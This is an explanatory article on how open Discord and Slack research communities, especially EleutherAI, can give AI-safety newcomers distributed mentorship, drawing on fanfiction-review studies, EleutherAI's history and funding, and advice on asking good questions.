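# Open online research communities as distributed mentorship in AI safety

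## What open research communities are, and how many people can mentor one newcomer

An open research community is an online group that anyone can join, where members discuss and carry out research in view of the other members. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence, several such communities run on the chat services Discord and Slack. Some members work at AI companies or universities. Others are students, programmers or people with unrelated jobs who want to do research but have nobody to supervise them. Such a newcomer may get a pointer from one member, a correction from another and encouragement from a third. Over a few months, this can add up to something like the guidance a doctoral student gets from a supervisor. This is called distributed mentorship. Researchers first described it among writers of Harry Potter and My Little Pony fan fiction,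 and the largest measurements of it also come from fan fiction communities.

Discord is a free chat application, and Slack is a similar one made for workplaces. A community's space is called a server on Discord and a workspace on Slack. Each contains channels, which are streams of messages on one subject, such as introductions or a particular project. Members can also message each other privately. In a community that is public by default, research discussion takes place in channels that every member can read, unless there is a reason for privacy. A newcomer can then learn by lurking (reading without posting) as experienced people argue about a result that is still in doubt.

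AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a neural network produces its output, and those who work on mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the network's internal computations. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent another network's internal activity with only a few active features at a time. People can then try to interpret those features.

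Much of this work needs only a computer and a freely available model, and a doctorate is less of a requirement than in most sciences. Gunness (2025), in *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as saying that two of the eight members of his team at Google DeepMind had finished a PhD. So somebody outside a university can reasonably hope to contribute, but they have no one to tell them which questions are worth a month of work, or that a surprising result is a bug. Gunness also estimates that a subfield often has fewer than a hundred people, so it is unlikely that any of them lives nearby.

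### Research communities and their neighbours

Many Discord servers with "AI" in the name do no research. Gunness, who has no formal education after high school and knows these servers as a member, sorts them into five kinds.

| Kind of community | What members come for | How a newcomer starts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-science lab | Joint work on open research questions | Introduces themselves, then joins a project or a reading group | Papers, reproducible code, tools, write-ups |
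| Graduate or industry chat server | Company, and help with their own work | Picks a role and chats | Friends, community, help with equipment |
| Study group | Learning a subject | Goes to roughly weekly meetings | People with new skills |
| Hackathon or start-up group | Co-founders, contacts, hiring | Fills in a form or joins a sprint | Prototypes |
| Software working group | Building and maintaining a tool | Picks an open issue | Code changes, release documents |

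The open-science lab is the open research community defined above, and its best-known example is EleutherAI. It differs from its neighbours in whose problem people are working on and whether anybody already knows the answer. In a help forum, which the graduate chat servers resemble, a member brings a private problem and leaves with a solution, and the person who answers has no further stake in it. A study group works through material that somebody else has already understood. A software project has a maintainer, who looks after the shared program, answers its users and decides which changes go in. It usually also has a list of known faults, from which a newcomer can see what needs doing. In a research community, several people share a question that nobody has answered yet, so advice is a matter of judgement and two competent advisers can disagree.

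Gunness acknowledges that the categories overlap, since the labs also run reading groups and maintain software. The essay puts the typical contributor at about master's level, which Gunness defines as being able to reimplement a recent paper's method in code, though the reading groups require no background. The classification is an insider's account, and Gunness was raising money to bring more people into these communities when the essay appeared, so the essay's claims about how well they work deserve more caution than its description of what they do.

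### Distributed mentorship

The idea of distributed mentorship comes from *Thousands of Positive Reviews* (2016), by Campbell, Aragon and colleagues at the University of Washington, who call it "distributed mentoring". They studied fanfiction, stories that fans write with characters or settings from existing books, films and series. Writers post their stories chapter by chapter on sites such as Fanfiction.net, where any reader can leave a comment, called a review.

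The team interviewed 28 authors by private message, 16 from Fanfiction.net and 12 from FIMFiction.net, a site for My Little Pony stories. They also spent more than a thousand hours over nine months taking part in the communities, reading stories and reviews and following five writing-help groups. Each researcher wrote and published a story, to learn what authors go through and to have some standing when approaching them. The researchers expected to find experienced writers mentoring less experienced ones, but mostly they found looser exchanges. In one group, a member posted a template for designing a villain; 21 others posted filled-in versions, and four added material and commented on what the rest had written. The member who posted the template received a good deal of instruction, though no one in the exchange was anyone's mentor.

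To explain this, Campbell and colleagues drew on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who had studied navigation on ships and argued that the thinking is distributed across the crew and their instruments rather than done by any one person. They argue that mentoring can work the same way. Each comment may be too slight to count as mentoring, but the comments stay on the page for anyone to read, and together they can provide what a mentor would.

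They name seven attributes of the process. An imagined case may help illustrate each one. A newcomer has tried to reproduce a published interpretability result on a small language model. Her effect is half as large as the paper's, and she posts her plot and code in a channel.

- *Aggregation* means that separate bits of advice from separate people make up a whole. One member notices that she scaled the data differently from the paper, another tells her to repeat the run with other random seeds, and a third links to an earlier failed replication.
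- *Accretion* means that the people who reply build on each other. Somebody answers the remark about scaling by saying that it only matters in the later layers, and somebody else adds a short script that checks for it.
- *Acceleration* is what Campbell and colleagues call the effect of disagreement. Two members argue over whether the gap is a mistake or a real property of smaller models, and in the course of arguing they hit on a test that would decide it.
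- *Abundance* is sheer volume, which can guide a person even when the comments are shallow. Her first three plots get no reaction, the fourth gets fifteen approving emoji, and she learns which result other people care about.
- *Availability* means that the exchange stays visible. Eight months later another newcomer with the same problem searches the server and finds the thread.
- *Asynchronicity* means that nobody has to be present at the same time. She posts before going to bed in Bangalore and wakes up to replies from Berlin and California.
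- *Affect* is emotional support. A member with several publications tells her that his own first replication failed too, and she carries on.

Campbell and colleagues note that the attributes overlap. For instance, accretion requires availability, since people can only build on replies they can see. Some attributes also depend on which software a community uses. A review stays attached to its chapter permanently, but Gunness observes that topics change fast on Discord and newer posts bury older ideas, which is why many groups keep separate channels and a written log. Availability is therefore probably weaker in a busy research channel than in the reviews of a piece of fiction.

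All 28 fanfiction authors told the interviewers that support from the community had helped them develop as writers. This evidence is weaker because the researchers looked for people who were currently active, had written fanfiction for more than a year and regularly received reviews. Somebody who posted two chapters, heard nothing and gave up could not have entered the sample. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who joined or stayed, not from what the community did for them. Campbell and colleagues wrote that because their study was observational, they could not claim for certain that distributed mentoring improves writing.

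### Measurements from Fanfiction.net

Whether reviews can teach a writer anything depends first on what they contain. *More Than Peer Production* (Evans, Davis and colleagues, 2016) continued the same project by sorting 4,500 reviews into 13 overlapping categories. *Measuring Distributed Mentoring in an Online Fanfiction Community* (Frens, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from the same research group, reports that 46.6% of the reviews addressed a specific aspect of the text, 35.1% were shallow and positive ("Great story!"), 27.6% urged the author to post more, and only 16.6% contained constructive or corrective feedback.

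Even that figure may overstate how much correction the reviews offer. Frens contrasts it with a 2015 study in which Magnifico and colleagues divided 118 reviews of two Hunger Games stories, posted on different sites, into 646 separate ideas. About 80% of the ideas were general reactions, and only about 8% asked the author to do anything. In the reviews of the Fanfiction.net story, 1.9% of the ideas identified a problem. Part of the gap arises because Evans and colleagues counted whole reviews, while Magnifico and colleagues counted ideas. A review with five compliments and one correction is one corrective review in the first study, but one corrective idea in six in the second. Two stories are also a very small sample. Still, by either count, most of what an author receives is encouragement, and someone who needs to hear what is wrong has to seek it out.

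Frens, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Reviews Matter*, tested whether reviews are associated with improvement in writing. They downloaded the site's chapters (about 28 million) and reviews (about 177 million). To measure the writing by computer, they used lexical diversity, the range of a writer's vocabulary. The program reads a text until distinct words make up only 72% of the words so far, then starts a new count from there. The score is the average length of these stretches in words. Texts with higher scores tend to get better marks from human judges. The average chapter scored 97, with a standard deviation of 22.

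The main analysis covers the first 50 chapters of every author who wrote at least two: 16,658,721 chapters by 1,065,606 authors. Frens and colleagues fitted a mixed linear model, a regression that estimates the effect of chosen quantities while allowing for differences between groups, in this case between fandoms (the communities around a given book or series). Leaving the fandom terms aside, the result was

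score = constant + 0.0018 × (reviews received so far) + 0.0032 × (days since starting).

A year of writing therefore goes with a rise of about 1.17 points, and so do 650 reviews (650 × 0.0018 = 1.17). Frens and colleagues stress this equivalence, but 1.17 points is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The median chapter came from an author with 59 earlier reviews, for whom the model predicts a gain of a tenth of a point. Cohen's f², which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, was below 0.001 for reviews, and by convention a small effect starts at 0.02. Both coefficients were statistically significant, but in a sample of sixteen million chapters almost any effect would be.

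In the short term, however, each extra review on a chapter was associated with a very slight drop in the diversity of the author's vocabulary in the next chapter, across 19.7 million pairs of consecutive chapters. Frens and colleagues had predicted an increase.

If the long-term correlation is real, it could arise because reviews help writers, because better writers attract more reviews, or because keen people read more, write more, and collect more reviews along the way. If authors who get no reviews tend to stop, the authors with long records are also a selected group. Frens and colleagues accept that their finding doesn't imply a causal relationship, but elsewhere in the paper they write that reviews "shape authors' writing", which is a stronger claim than their model can support.

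In the dissertation, Frens returned to the problem with a model that predicts each chapter's score from the previous chapter's score and the reviews that arrived in between. Specific comments and shallow positive reviews were associated with a higher score on the next chapter, and demands for an update with a lower one. Authors who had written specific reviews of other people's stories also scored higher afterwards, which fits the old observation that tutors learn from tutoring. Because the reviews come before the chapter being scored, the model rules out the simplest version of the idea that better writing causes the reviews. Frens concludes that it rules out the idea altogether, but readers also respond to things that a vocabulary count misses, such as plot or care in revision, and an author who has those qualities in one chapter probably has them in the next. The reviews might then be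 a sign of improvement already under way. Only an experiment that assigned feedback at random would settle the question, and Frens points out that an experimenter can hardly supply the genuinely interested readers on whom this kind of mentorship depends.

Some reviewers give an author much more mentoring than others do. *Mentorship Network Structure* (Davis, Frens and colleagues, 2020) counted a relationship wherever a reader and an author had at least two reviews between them over at least a month, and found 53 million on the site. It then grouped the most active users' relationships by how often the reviews came, and found that each network had two or three layers. In the three-layer networks, an author had on average about 5 reviewers who each wrote about eight times a month, 18 who wrote about three times, and 48 who wrote about once.

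The close circle gave somewhat better feedback. Seen from the reviewer's side, 55.3% of reviews in the innermost layer made specific comments on the text, against 49.8% in the outermost. Calls for an update rose from 17.6% of reviews in the innermost layer to 27.9% in the outermost. The gap in specific comments is small, given that the program that classified the reviews was right about such comments only 75% of the time. Davis and colleagues emphasise the value of the inner circle, but of roughly 22 million specific reviews, 14 million came through the outermost relationships and only 1.3 million through the innermost. A remark from a regular reader is a little more likely to be useful, but most of the useful remarks came from people who turned up about once a month. This is rather good evidence that the mentoring is distributed, at least in where the advice comes from.

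Only a small minority of authors received abundant reviews. The layers describe only authors with at least 25 relationships and ten or more reviews a month, who made up 4.86% of the authors in the network and received 73% of all the reviews on the site. Counting reviews also reveals little about lurkers, who may learn from exchanges they never join.

### From fiction to research

Campbell and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for other online groups. The communities they observed were unusually civil, perhaps because of habits that go back to the letter pages of printed fan magazines. The researchers doubted that every community without such a history would be supportive enough.

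Research differs in ways that probably matter more. Praise from twenty readers is real evidence that a story works, because any reader can say whether it moved them. But approval of a graph is no evidence that the experiment behind it was sound, since an error in the code may be invisible to everyone who hasn't run it. Abundance, the only attribute that Frens and colleagues quantified, therefore seems the least likely to carry over to research, and it could even mislead a newcomer who mistakes enthusiasm for confirmation.

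Useful replies also take more work in research than in fanfiction. A fan who has already read a chapter for pleasure can review it in a minute. To find out why a replication failed, somebody has to read another person's code, and only a few people in the server may be able to do that. Expertise is also more widely spread in fanfiction, where a writer with weak grammar may know the source books better than anyone and can help others in return. A research newcomer has less to offer, though someone from statistics or neuroscience may well know things that the rest of the channel does not.

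A writer can get comments just by posting a story, but a newcomer to a research channel usually has to ask something first, and asking a good question takes some of the knowledge the newcomer came to get.

The argument for applying the idea to research communities rests on features of the online medium they share with fiction sites. On a research server, as on a fiction site, people reply from different time zones, other members can publicly correct a bad answer, and the discussion remains searchable. Disagreement may be more useful in research than in fiction, since research questions often have a correct answer. The work on fanfiction seems to be a good account of how scattered advice can accumulate, but it is very weak evidence that such advice will make a research newcomer a better researcher.

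### Learning through small tasks

Besides advice, a community can offer newcomers a chance to learn by taking part in its work. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger studied how apprentices learn a trade and found that formal teaching often had little to do with it. As Frens recounts their work, beginners started with small, low-risk tasks, learned the group's aims and habits through those tasks, and gradually moved towards the central work. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. The tasks are peripheral because little depends on them, and the participation is legitimate because the work is real and the group accepts the beginner as belonging there.

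In an AI research community, a newcomer might start at the edge by correcting a project's instructions, then run someone else's test on one more model, then run their own experiment, and eventually lead a paper. Gunness describes something close to the first steps, where people who are not yet ready for research join a project to clean data for it and sometimes learn along the way.

Distributed mentorship is about the advice newcomers receive, whereas legitimate peripheral participation is about the tasks they do. Lave and Wenger also assumed that every beginner moves towards a centre of skilled practice. Campbell and colleagues saw no such centre in fanfiction, where the same person could be a master of one aspect of the craft and an apprentice in another. A research community is somewhere in between, since people bring different skills but most would agree on who can lead a paper.

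A newcomer can easily get advice without useful work to do, or the reverse. One may get friendly and accurate answers for months but never have a piece of work that anyone is waiting for. Another may spend the same months cleaning a dataset without hearing from anyone why it matters or how to do the next thing. More people willing to answer questions would help the second newcomer, but the first needs somebody to break a project into pieces small enough to hand over. A crowd of occasional advisers will not do that unless someone organizes it.

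## EleutherAI, a research group run on a public Discord server

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that does most of its work on a Discord server anyone can join. It began in July 2020 as a hobby. OpenAI had recently announced GPT-3, a large language model that only selected people could use. On another group's server, Connor Leahy posted half-jokingly about a paper that made training such a model seem almost possible, and another member took the idea seriously. Leahy already had free use of TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI recalls that the participants did not expect to get far but had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic. They filled the other server's channels with the project until they decided to open their own server.

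Most of the early members came from outside academic machine learning, and were mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper by members about their own group. They wanted a model like GPT-3 to be open to public study, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. They assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, and released it at the start of 2021. They then trained and gave away a series of models, ending in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The cloud company CoreWeave lent the hardware for free, on condition that the group publish the result. The group never matched its original target, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but at the time no larger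 English language model than GPT-NeoX-20B was publicly available.

### What members can see

EleutherAI has no formal membership, and anyone who takes part may call themselves a member. Phang and colleagues describe two main types of channel. General discussion channels range from casual conversation to technical argument about research, and project channels are for coordinating particular pieces of work. Newcomers can immediately read everything except a few private channels for administrators and moderators.

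The group keeps the number of discussion channels small. Phang and colleagues admit that this makes conversations chaotic and overlapping, but they think it also makes members more aware of what others are doing, and so more likely to find something to work on together. They compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can walk the halls and listen to people at work.

Members also rarely use calls. They hold a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups and a casual weekly chat, but they discuss and plan nearly all research in writing. This matters for newcomers, who would have nothing to read if researchers held these discussions over video calls.

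Other open projects of the period kept more of their work out of view. BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand volunteers that trained the language model BLOOM, ran on a Slack workspace that Phang and colleagues describe as invite-only and closed to anyone not taking part. Joining was fairly easy, but outsiders could not look around first. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, an interview study of 14 open language-model projects, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report that BigScience began with 200 to 300 targeted invitations and followed them with open ones, which attracted around a thousand people. LAION, which builds large public image datasets, had a public Discord server, but Phang and colleagues write that its members made heavy use of private threads and did much of their research on a second, private server until it was ready to show. This is a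 rival's description, and it may be unfair or out of date.

Work done in public can still go unnoticed. When the group began training GPT-NeoX-20B, it left the live record of the run open on the web without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as the organizers could tell, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan noticed first. Everyone there ignored that user until other people rediscovered the page more than a week later.

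### From an idea to an announcement

A project starts when a member wants to answer a question or build something. Phang and colleagues say the idea usually comes from a new paper or model, or from a question left over from an existing project. The member normally runs the first experiments alone and doesn't need a committee's approval. If the experiments fail, little is lost except the member's time.

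If the early results attract interest, the member recruits volunteers from the server. Once the project's scope is reasonably clear, they can ask for a share of the group's computing resources, since many experiments on large models can't be run on a home computer. The project may also get a dedicated channel, mainly so that the people involved can discuss details without crowding out everybody else. Other members read the channel to keep up with the project, and some offer to track down a bug or contribute knowledge that the team lacks. When a project with substantial EleutherAI participation is finished, the organizers announce it to the whole server.

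Real projects are often less orderly than this. In the spring of 2021, members developed VQGAN-CLIP, a method that combines two existing models to make pictures from a written description. They shared it as a notebook, a program that anyone can run in a web browser, and other people quickly produced variants and improvements. The group wrote the paper about a year later, when the method was already widely used. This order helps learners because they can change a working program and see what happens long before there is a paper to read.

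Members can also take over projects that others have left. Early in 2022, three members developed the "tuned lens", a tool that shows what a language model would predict at each stage of its internal computation. The work stalled when one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose, who had joined the server after a friend told her about the research in one of its channels, took up the work and expanded it into several projects. In many laboratories, an outsider would never have heard of the unfinished tool and so could not have taken it over.

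Phang and colleagues call this way of organizing projects entirely grassroots, but an EleutherAI interviewee gave Linåker and colleagues a more qualified account. The core team makes the final decisions about its two most widely used programs, one for training models and one for testing them. Thousands of people rely on the testing program, and a careless change could break their work. Outside contributions to the training program are rare because few people have the expertise. The team exercises much less control over new projects. The interviewee described people who bring an idea to the staff, hear that nobody has time to lead it, and are then asked if they would like to lead it themselves. This can be a remarkable opportunity for someone who is ready for it, but it is less useful to someone who needs a supervisor, since the staff make the offer because they are short of time.

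### How the layout could mentor a newcomer

Several attributes of distributed mentorship seem to follow from how the server works. Discussions are written down, so people can read them later (availability), and there are no calls, so people can take part at different times (asynchronicity). Since anyone can read a project channel, newcomers may get advice from people they would not have known to ask. Phang and colleagues add that Discord's informal tone makes researchers more willing to share details of their code, guesses with only partial support, and negative results. Published papers usually leave these out, but they are much of what a student learns from sitting near an experienced researcher.

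The chat history is probably less helpful than Phang and colleagues suggest. They write that it lets newcomers catch up on a project and contribute with minimal friction. But newcomers can only search for terms they already know, and the answer may be in the middle of three overlapping conversations. The channel is much easier to understand for someone who follows it as the work happens than for someone who arrives later.

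The server also offered small tasks. EleutherAI's *Get Involved*, an undated page from the time when the group was building GPT-NeoX, lists the help it needed by skill and names a person to ask or a channel to visit. People who could write scripts were able to collect and clean data or work on the testing program. Web designers were occasionally needed. Linguists could help find out whether language models improve with size in the same way across languages, and mathematicians could work on networks with built-in symmetries. Somebody has to divide the work into pieces before making a list like this, which is some of the organizing that a crowd of advisers cannot do.

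According to the page, the group mainly needs people who can already build deep-learning systems and has "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks". It invites everyone else to stay on the server and learn, which in practice meant lurking until a task came up.

Some early members described how they became involved. Laurence Golding, a web developer, came from a Reddit post because he was bored, and spent the next month scraping and processing data. He wrote in the first-year retrospective that he had learned how much tedious work goes into published papers, and that machine-learning methods often work badly on datasets other than the one they were developed on. Janko Prester was a front-end engineer, building the parts of websites that users see. Machine-learning engineers dislike JavaScript, the main language for that work, but still need it, and Prester called this the entry ticket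 to some of the best projects he had worked on. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, at first only read the discussions, and thought it couldn't hurt to stay. Five months later he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX and was writing papers and maintaining the group's website.

These accounts fit legitimate peripheral participation fairly well. Golding and Prester each began with real work at the edge of a project, and Prester's was work that the central people didn't want to do. The accounts are weaker evidence of distributed mentorship, since none of the three men describes the advice he received. Members quoted in the group's second retrospective, which covers mid-2021 to the end of 2022, provide stronger evidence. One who came looking for an open-source coding assistant wrote of the "amazing folks" who guided him, and Hailey Schoelkopf wrote that people were willing to share knowledge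 with her as long as she was willing to learn. But Schoelkopf had met two of the group's members through BigScience, so she may not have arrived as a stranger.

Phang and colleagues report seeing people with little computer science and no research experience become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they don't say how many such people there were or how many others tried. EleutherAI also asked members for their reflections, but it asked those who were still around to celebrate an anniversary rather than a random sample. One of them, Horace He, observed that many people offer to help, and those who stay have nothing in common except an interest in pushing the research forward. If he was right, the server's apparent effect is at least partly a selection effect.

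### Alignment channels and reading groups

EleutherAI argued from the start that outsiders could do useful safety research if they had large models to study. According to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, several core members thought alignment was important, but for some time they mostly discussed it in a single channel while working on other projects.

As the group grew, its single channel became many, each for a different part of the subject. Interest rose noticeably in early 2022. Members discussed methods they could try on existing models, such as interpretability, and much more abstract questions, such as how to compare outcomes when the amount of good at stake might be infinite. A few ideas reached specialist forums outside the server. Some members won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI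 system to report what it knows when its training gives it no clear reason to.

The reading groups were more structured. One introduced newer members to the field using a modified version of a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Another looked for new papers on interpretability and invited their authors to present them. For newcomers, this group may have been the closest thing on the server to a university seminar, because people with no academic position could ask an author directly why an experiment worked. Reading groups also need less from their leaders than research projects do, since participants can learn from a paper without anyone finding them a task.

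Alignment eventually became the main concern of much of EleutherAI's leadership, and all three founders, who could supervise work in the group, left to work on alignment full-time elsewhere. In a second retrospective, EleutherAI says that discussion and reading groups continued after these departures, but that the group was no longer in a good position to do alignment research other than interpretability.

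Interpretability research on the server grew. By the end of 2022, nearly a dozen people were working on papers from two projects, one on how a model changes during training and the other on eliciting latent knowledge. The original channel became so crowded that the organizers set up a new section of the server for the subject.

### What goes wrong

Phang and colleagues report three difficulties with doing research in public with volunteers. One is that a volunteer who is excited by a new project may gradually do less, deliver work late or not deliver it at all, and nobody can make them finish. Something similar happened during the training of GPT-NeoX-20B. The team wanted to keep every saved copy of the model but hadn't set aside enough disk space, so somebody had to move the files by hand from time to time. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed. Leahy later concluded that volunteers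 will rarely take on dull work unless somebody pays them.

Mentorship also suffers when people fade from a project, though Phang and colleagues discuss fading only as a cause of delay. A newcomer may spend weeks preparing data for a project whose leader then loses interest. A doctoral supervisor can also neglect a student, but the university has at least assigned someone to supervise.

The second difficulty is scooping, when others publish an idea first. Anyone can read the project channels, including researchers at companies with far more computing power, and some ideas have appeared elsewhere without credit to EleutherAI. The group has responded by describing unpublished findings on its blog and citing its own Twitter posts as evidence that it had an idea first. Phang and colleagues concede that this doesn't always work, but they accept the loss in order to work in the open. The loss is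 probably worse for a newcomer without a degree, who may have been counting on that paper to show what they can do, than for an established researcher with other publications.

Finally, some things should not be public, because AI research can be dual-use, meaning that people can use it for harm as well as good. EleutherAI can think carefully before it releases a model, but nobody can review every message before it appears on an open server. Phang and colleagues say they rely on community norms instead, but they don't give an example of a norm stopping anyone.

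People who worry about AI risk disagree about how serious the risks of openness are. Belrose, who favours openness, wrote in the second retrospective that too many researchers concerned with alignment consider open models and open publication harmful, either because they speed up AI development or because they help the wrong people. Leahy became somewhat more cautious, and a joke in the retrospective mentions that he could require employees at his new company not to share hazardous information. EleutherAI later committed to pursuing only projects that it believed would not increase existential risk on balance, but this commitment does not cover what strangers may post in a discussion channel.

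### The lull of 2022

After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI went through a lull so long that its members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. The second retrospective dates the lull to April through July 2022. Phang and colleagues' 2022 paper doesn't mention it and attributes the group's success largely to doing research in public.

The lull began when companies hired members away. Members had spent up to two years learning to train large models, a skill that very few people had and companies badly wanted. Stella Biderman, who later led the group's recovery, came to think it was extremely hard to keep people when you taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work unpaid. Some leaders founded their own organizations. Others took jobs, and Stability AI hired most of the members who had experience with text-to-image models.

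As members left, research on text-to-image models gradually moved out of the server with them, even though Stability AI let its employees publish openly and some of those employees still collaborated with EleutherAI members. Several people who stayed were busy with projects that others organized, including BigScience. They might still come by to talk, but visitors could no longer watch them do research because they were doing it in other groups' channels. Apart from the overdue VQGAN-CLIP paper, EleutherAI as an organization led very little research in these months.

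This left less for anybody else to join. The retrospective describes a vicious cycle in which people left to work where there was more activity, which reduced the activity at EleutherAI further. It also says that being near people who did research had been one of the main attractions, even for members who took no part in projects. A newcomer in the summer of 2022 would therefore have found fewer experts to answer questions, fewer experiments to follow and fewer small tasks to take on.

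Unlike a university department, which still has posts to fill and admitted students to supervise when people leave, EleutherAI had no posts, and in principle everyone could leave in the same month. The timing may have made things worse, because many members had been waiting for GPT-NeoX-20B and its release left no obvious next goal. However, the retrospective attributes the trouble mostly to the departures.

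### Bringing the work back, and paying for it

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 on a plan to revive the group. She reasoned that the core problem was getting people to organize their work on the server again, because people came there for access to others doing research. She started by opening a channel for her own project, Pythia, and persuading two other researchers, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to move the organization of their existing research into public channels. She also helped current and former contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part-time, much of it with support from Stability AI.

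Pythia came out in December 2022. It is a set of language models of different sizes, made for studying how models develop during training. The second retrospective describes a flurry of research on the server by then. It's hard to tell how much moving the work into public contributed, because the funding arrived at the same time. Researchers might have returned to private channels just as readily if someone had paid them. But newcomers could only learn from or help with work they could see, so the move mattered for them whatever brought the researchers back.

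The part-time funding led to a non-profit research institute, which EleutherAI announced in early 2023. EleutherAI said that more than twenty of its regular contributors were now doing research full-time, and explained that most people could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. Donations and grants paid for the institute. The Decoder's news report *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, CoreWeave, the AI company Hugging Face and the design company Canva among the funders. Some of these companies had an interest in EleutherAI's work, and Stability AI had earlier hired away many of the group's volunteers.

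The founders of the institute promised to keep the server open and the research public, but they changed the focus of the research. By the end of 2022, several models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B were freely available, so EleutherAI no longer had to train large models to give researchers access to them. It could concentrate on interpretability, alignment and how models learn. This probably helped newcomers too, because studying a small existing model takes far less computing power than training a large new one.

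Salaries deal with the first step in the lull better than with the rest. A paid researcher has less reason to leave and can reasonably be asked to move files between disks. But paid staff also have agreed duties and limited time, and those duties may not include answering strangers. EleutherAI says it does not strongly distinguish between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators on the server. Even so, the interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that staff shortages now determine which ideas the group hands to somebody else to lead.

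In late 2026 EleutherAI reports 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and external collaborators. That is fewer staff than the twenty or more full-time researchers it announced in 2023. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* lists more than 200 members active each month, over 150 "community researchers", and participants from more than thirty countries. It doesn't define these categories, so readers can't tell from them how many visitors go on to do research. The group says it has given over a million dollars to community projects, and it supports other research communities with money, computing power and technical help.

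EleutherAI now reports more than 200 papers from its work. It divides its current work into three areas: building open models, datasets and software; studying how models learn; and safety. The safety research includes safeguards for openly released models that still hold after retraining, as well as studies of deception and of whether models can tell when they are being tested. The institute also runs a mentored summer programme for people with little research experience. The Discord server is still its main place of work, although EleutherAI asks people who come to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

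## Asking and answering on a server that is open but not for beginners

Anyone can read EleutherAI's server, but the group does not offer to teach everyone who arrives. According to EleutherAI's *FAQ*, an undated page on its website, the server is "not really a place for beginners to learn about ML and AI". The group encourages beginners to lurk, and it keeps a channel of links to Discord servers that suit them better, such as LearnAITogether and the server of fast.ai, which teaches a free deep learning course. It advises prospective contributors to explore the server to see who is working on what, read the rules, and then introduce themselves or send a private message to the leader of a project that interests them.

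Other accounts of the server are more encouraging. When EleutherAI was building its first language models, it wrote on its *About Us* page that the server welcomed contributors of all backgrounds. In 2022, Phang and colleagues claimed that people with no research experience had become core contributors within weeks. When someone on LessWrong advertised for a paid alignment tutor, one commenter recommended EleutherAI's alignment channels instead. The commenter usually got insightful answers there the same day, and had started answering other people's questions to improve their own understanding.

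These accounts can all be true, because they are about different kinds of beginner. The FAQ entry is for people who are new to machine learning and need a course in the basics. The people Phang and colleagues had in mind may well have known a lot of mathematics, or another subject that a project needed. Formal qualifications are a poor guide to who is a beginner. Gunness remarks that even some people with doctorates can't re-implement a recent paper. The LessWrong commenter had already read a book on alignment and was following the field's main forum. They asked what researchers thought of certain ideas, and they could understand the answer without being able to write code. The server also had an alignment channel for beginners and another for general discussion, so newcomers to alignment had somewhere to start.

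Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even members who take no part in a project feel welcome to ask questions about it, but a learner who closely follows EleutherAI's current request to observe will ask very little. The group may have become stricter as more people arrived, or the paper may have described the server at its best. It is impossible to tell which from the successes without a count of the people who asked and got no reply. Most plausibly, the server has been very good for a minority of newcomers who arrived with some background to build on, and the FAQ is sensible advice for most of the rest.

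### One question, from the first search to the last reply

A newcomer with a question should first search the server, since somebody may have already answered it. In *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied public chat rooms attached to software projects and noticed that people sometimes posted questions very similar to earlier ones. They think this is a large part of why some questions got no reply. They also admit that earlier questions are hard to find among so many messages, so a failed search doesn't prove that a question is new.

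A general channel usually has the most readers and the most traffic. *Twitch Third-Party Developers' Support Seeking and Provision Practices on Discord* (2026) describes a server for people who build tools for the streaming site Twitch, where most of the discussion took place in a channel called "lobby". On a research server, a project channel has fewer readers, but they are the people who know the project. Of the unanswered questions that Shi and colleagues read, 30% had appeared in the middle of a busy conversation about something else, where other messages can easily bury them. The study doesn't give the same figure for answered questions, so we can't tell how much interrupting lowers the chance of an answer, but waiting for a pause takes little effort.

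Then the newcomer has to write the question. An invented example may help here. A student has trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model, and most of its features never become active, so they represent nothing. A poor version of her question would be:

> Does anyone know about sparse autoencoders? Mine isn't working.

A good version would be:

> I trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 20 million tokens. On a million new tokens, about 3,400 of the features never activate. When I halved the sparsity penalty, only 200 came back. I searched this channel for "dead features" but found only posts about much bigger models. Is this normal for such a short run, or does it look like a bug? The code is linked below.

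An expert could answer the good version in a minute. With the poor version, the expert would first have to ask which model it was, what "isn't working" meant and what the asker had tried, and might be asleep by the time she replied. Shi and colleagues call this back-and-forth the "clarifying question" pattern and advise people to shorten it by including example code or data from the start. The *Community Code of Conduct* for the Slack community run by the machine-learning podcast TWIML says newcomers often open with "does anyone know about" and asks members to be specific.

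Some evidence supports this advice. *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions in the Gitter Platform* (Ehsan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of the same chat service, found that clear and concise questions were more likely to get a response than poorly written ones. Details in the message itself also helped more than links to outside pages, which is why the student puts her numbers in the text and links only to the code. But people who write clear questions may also ask easier ones, so better writing may not explain the whole difference.

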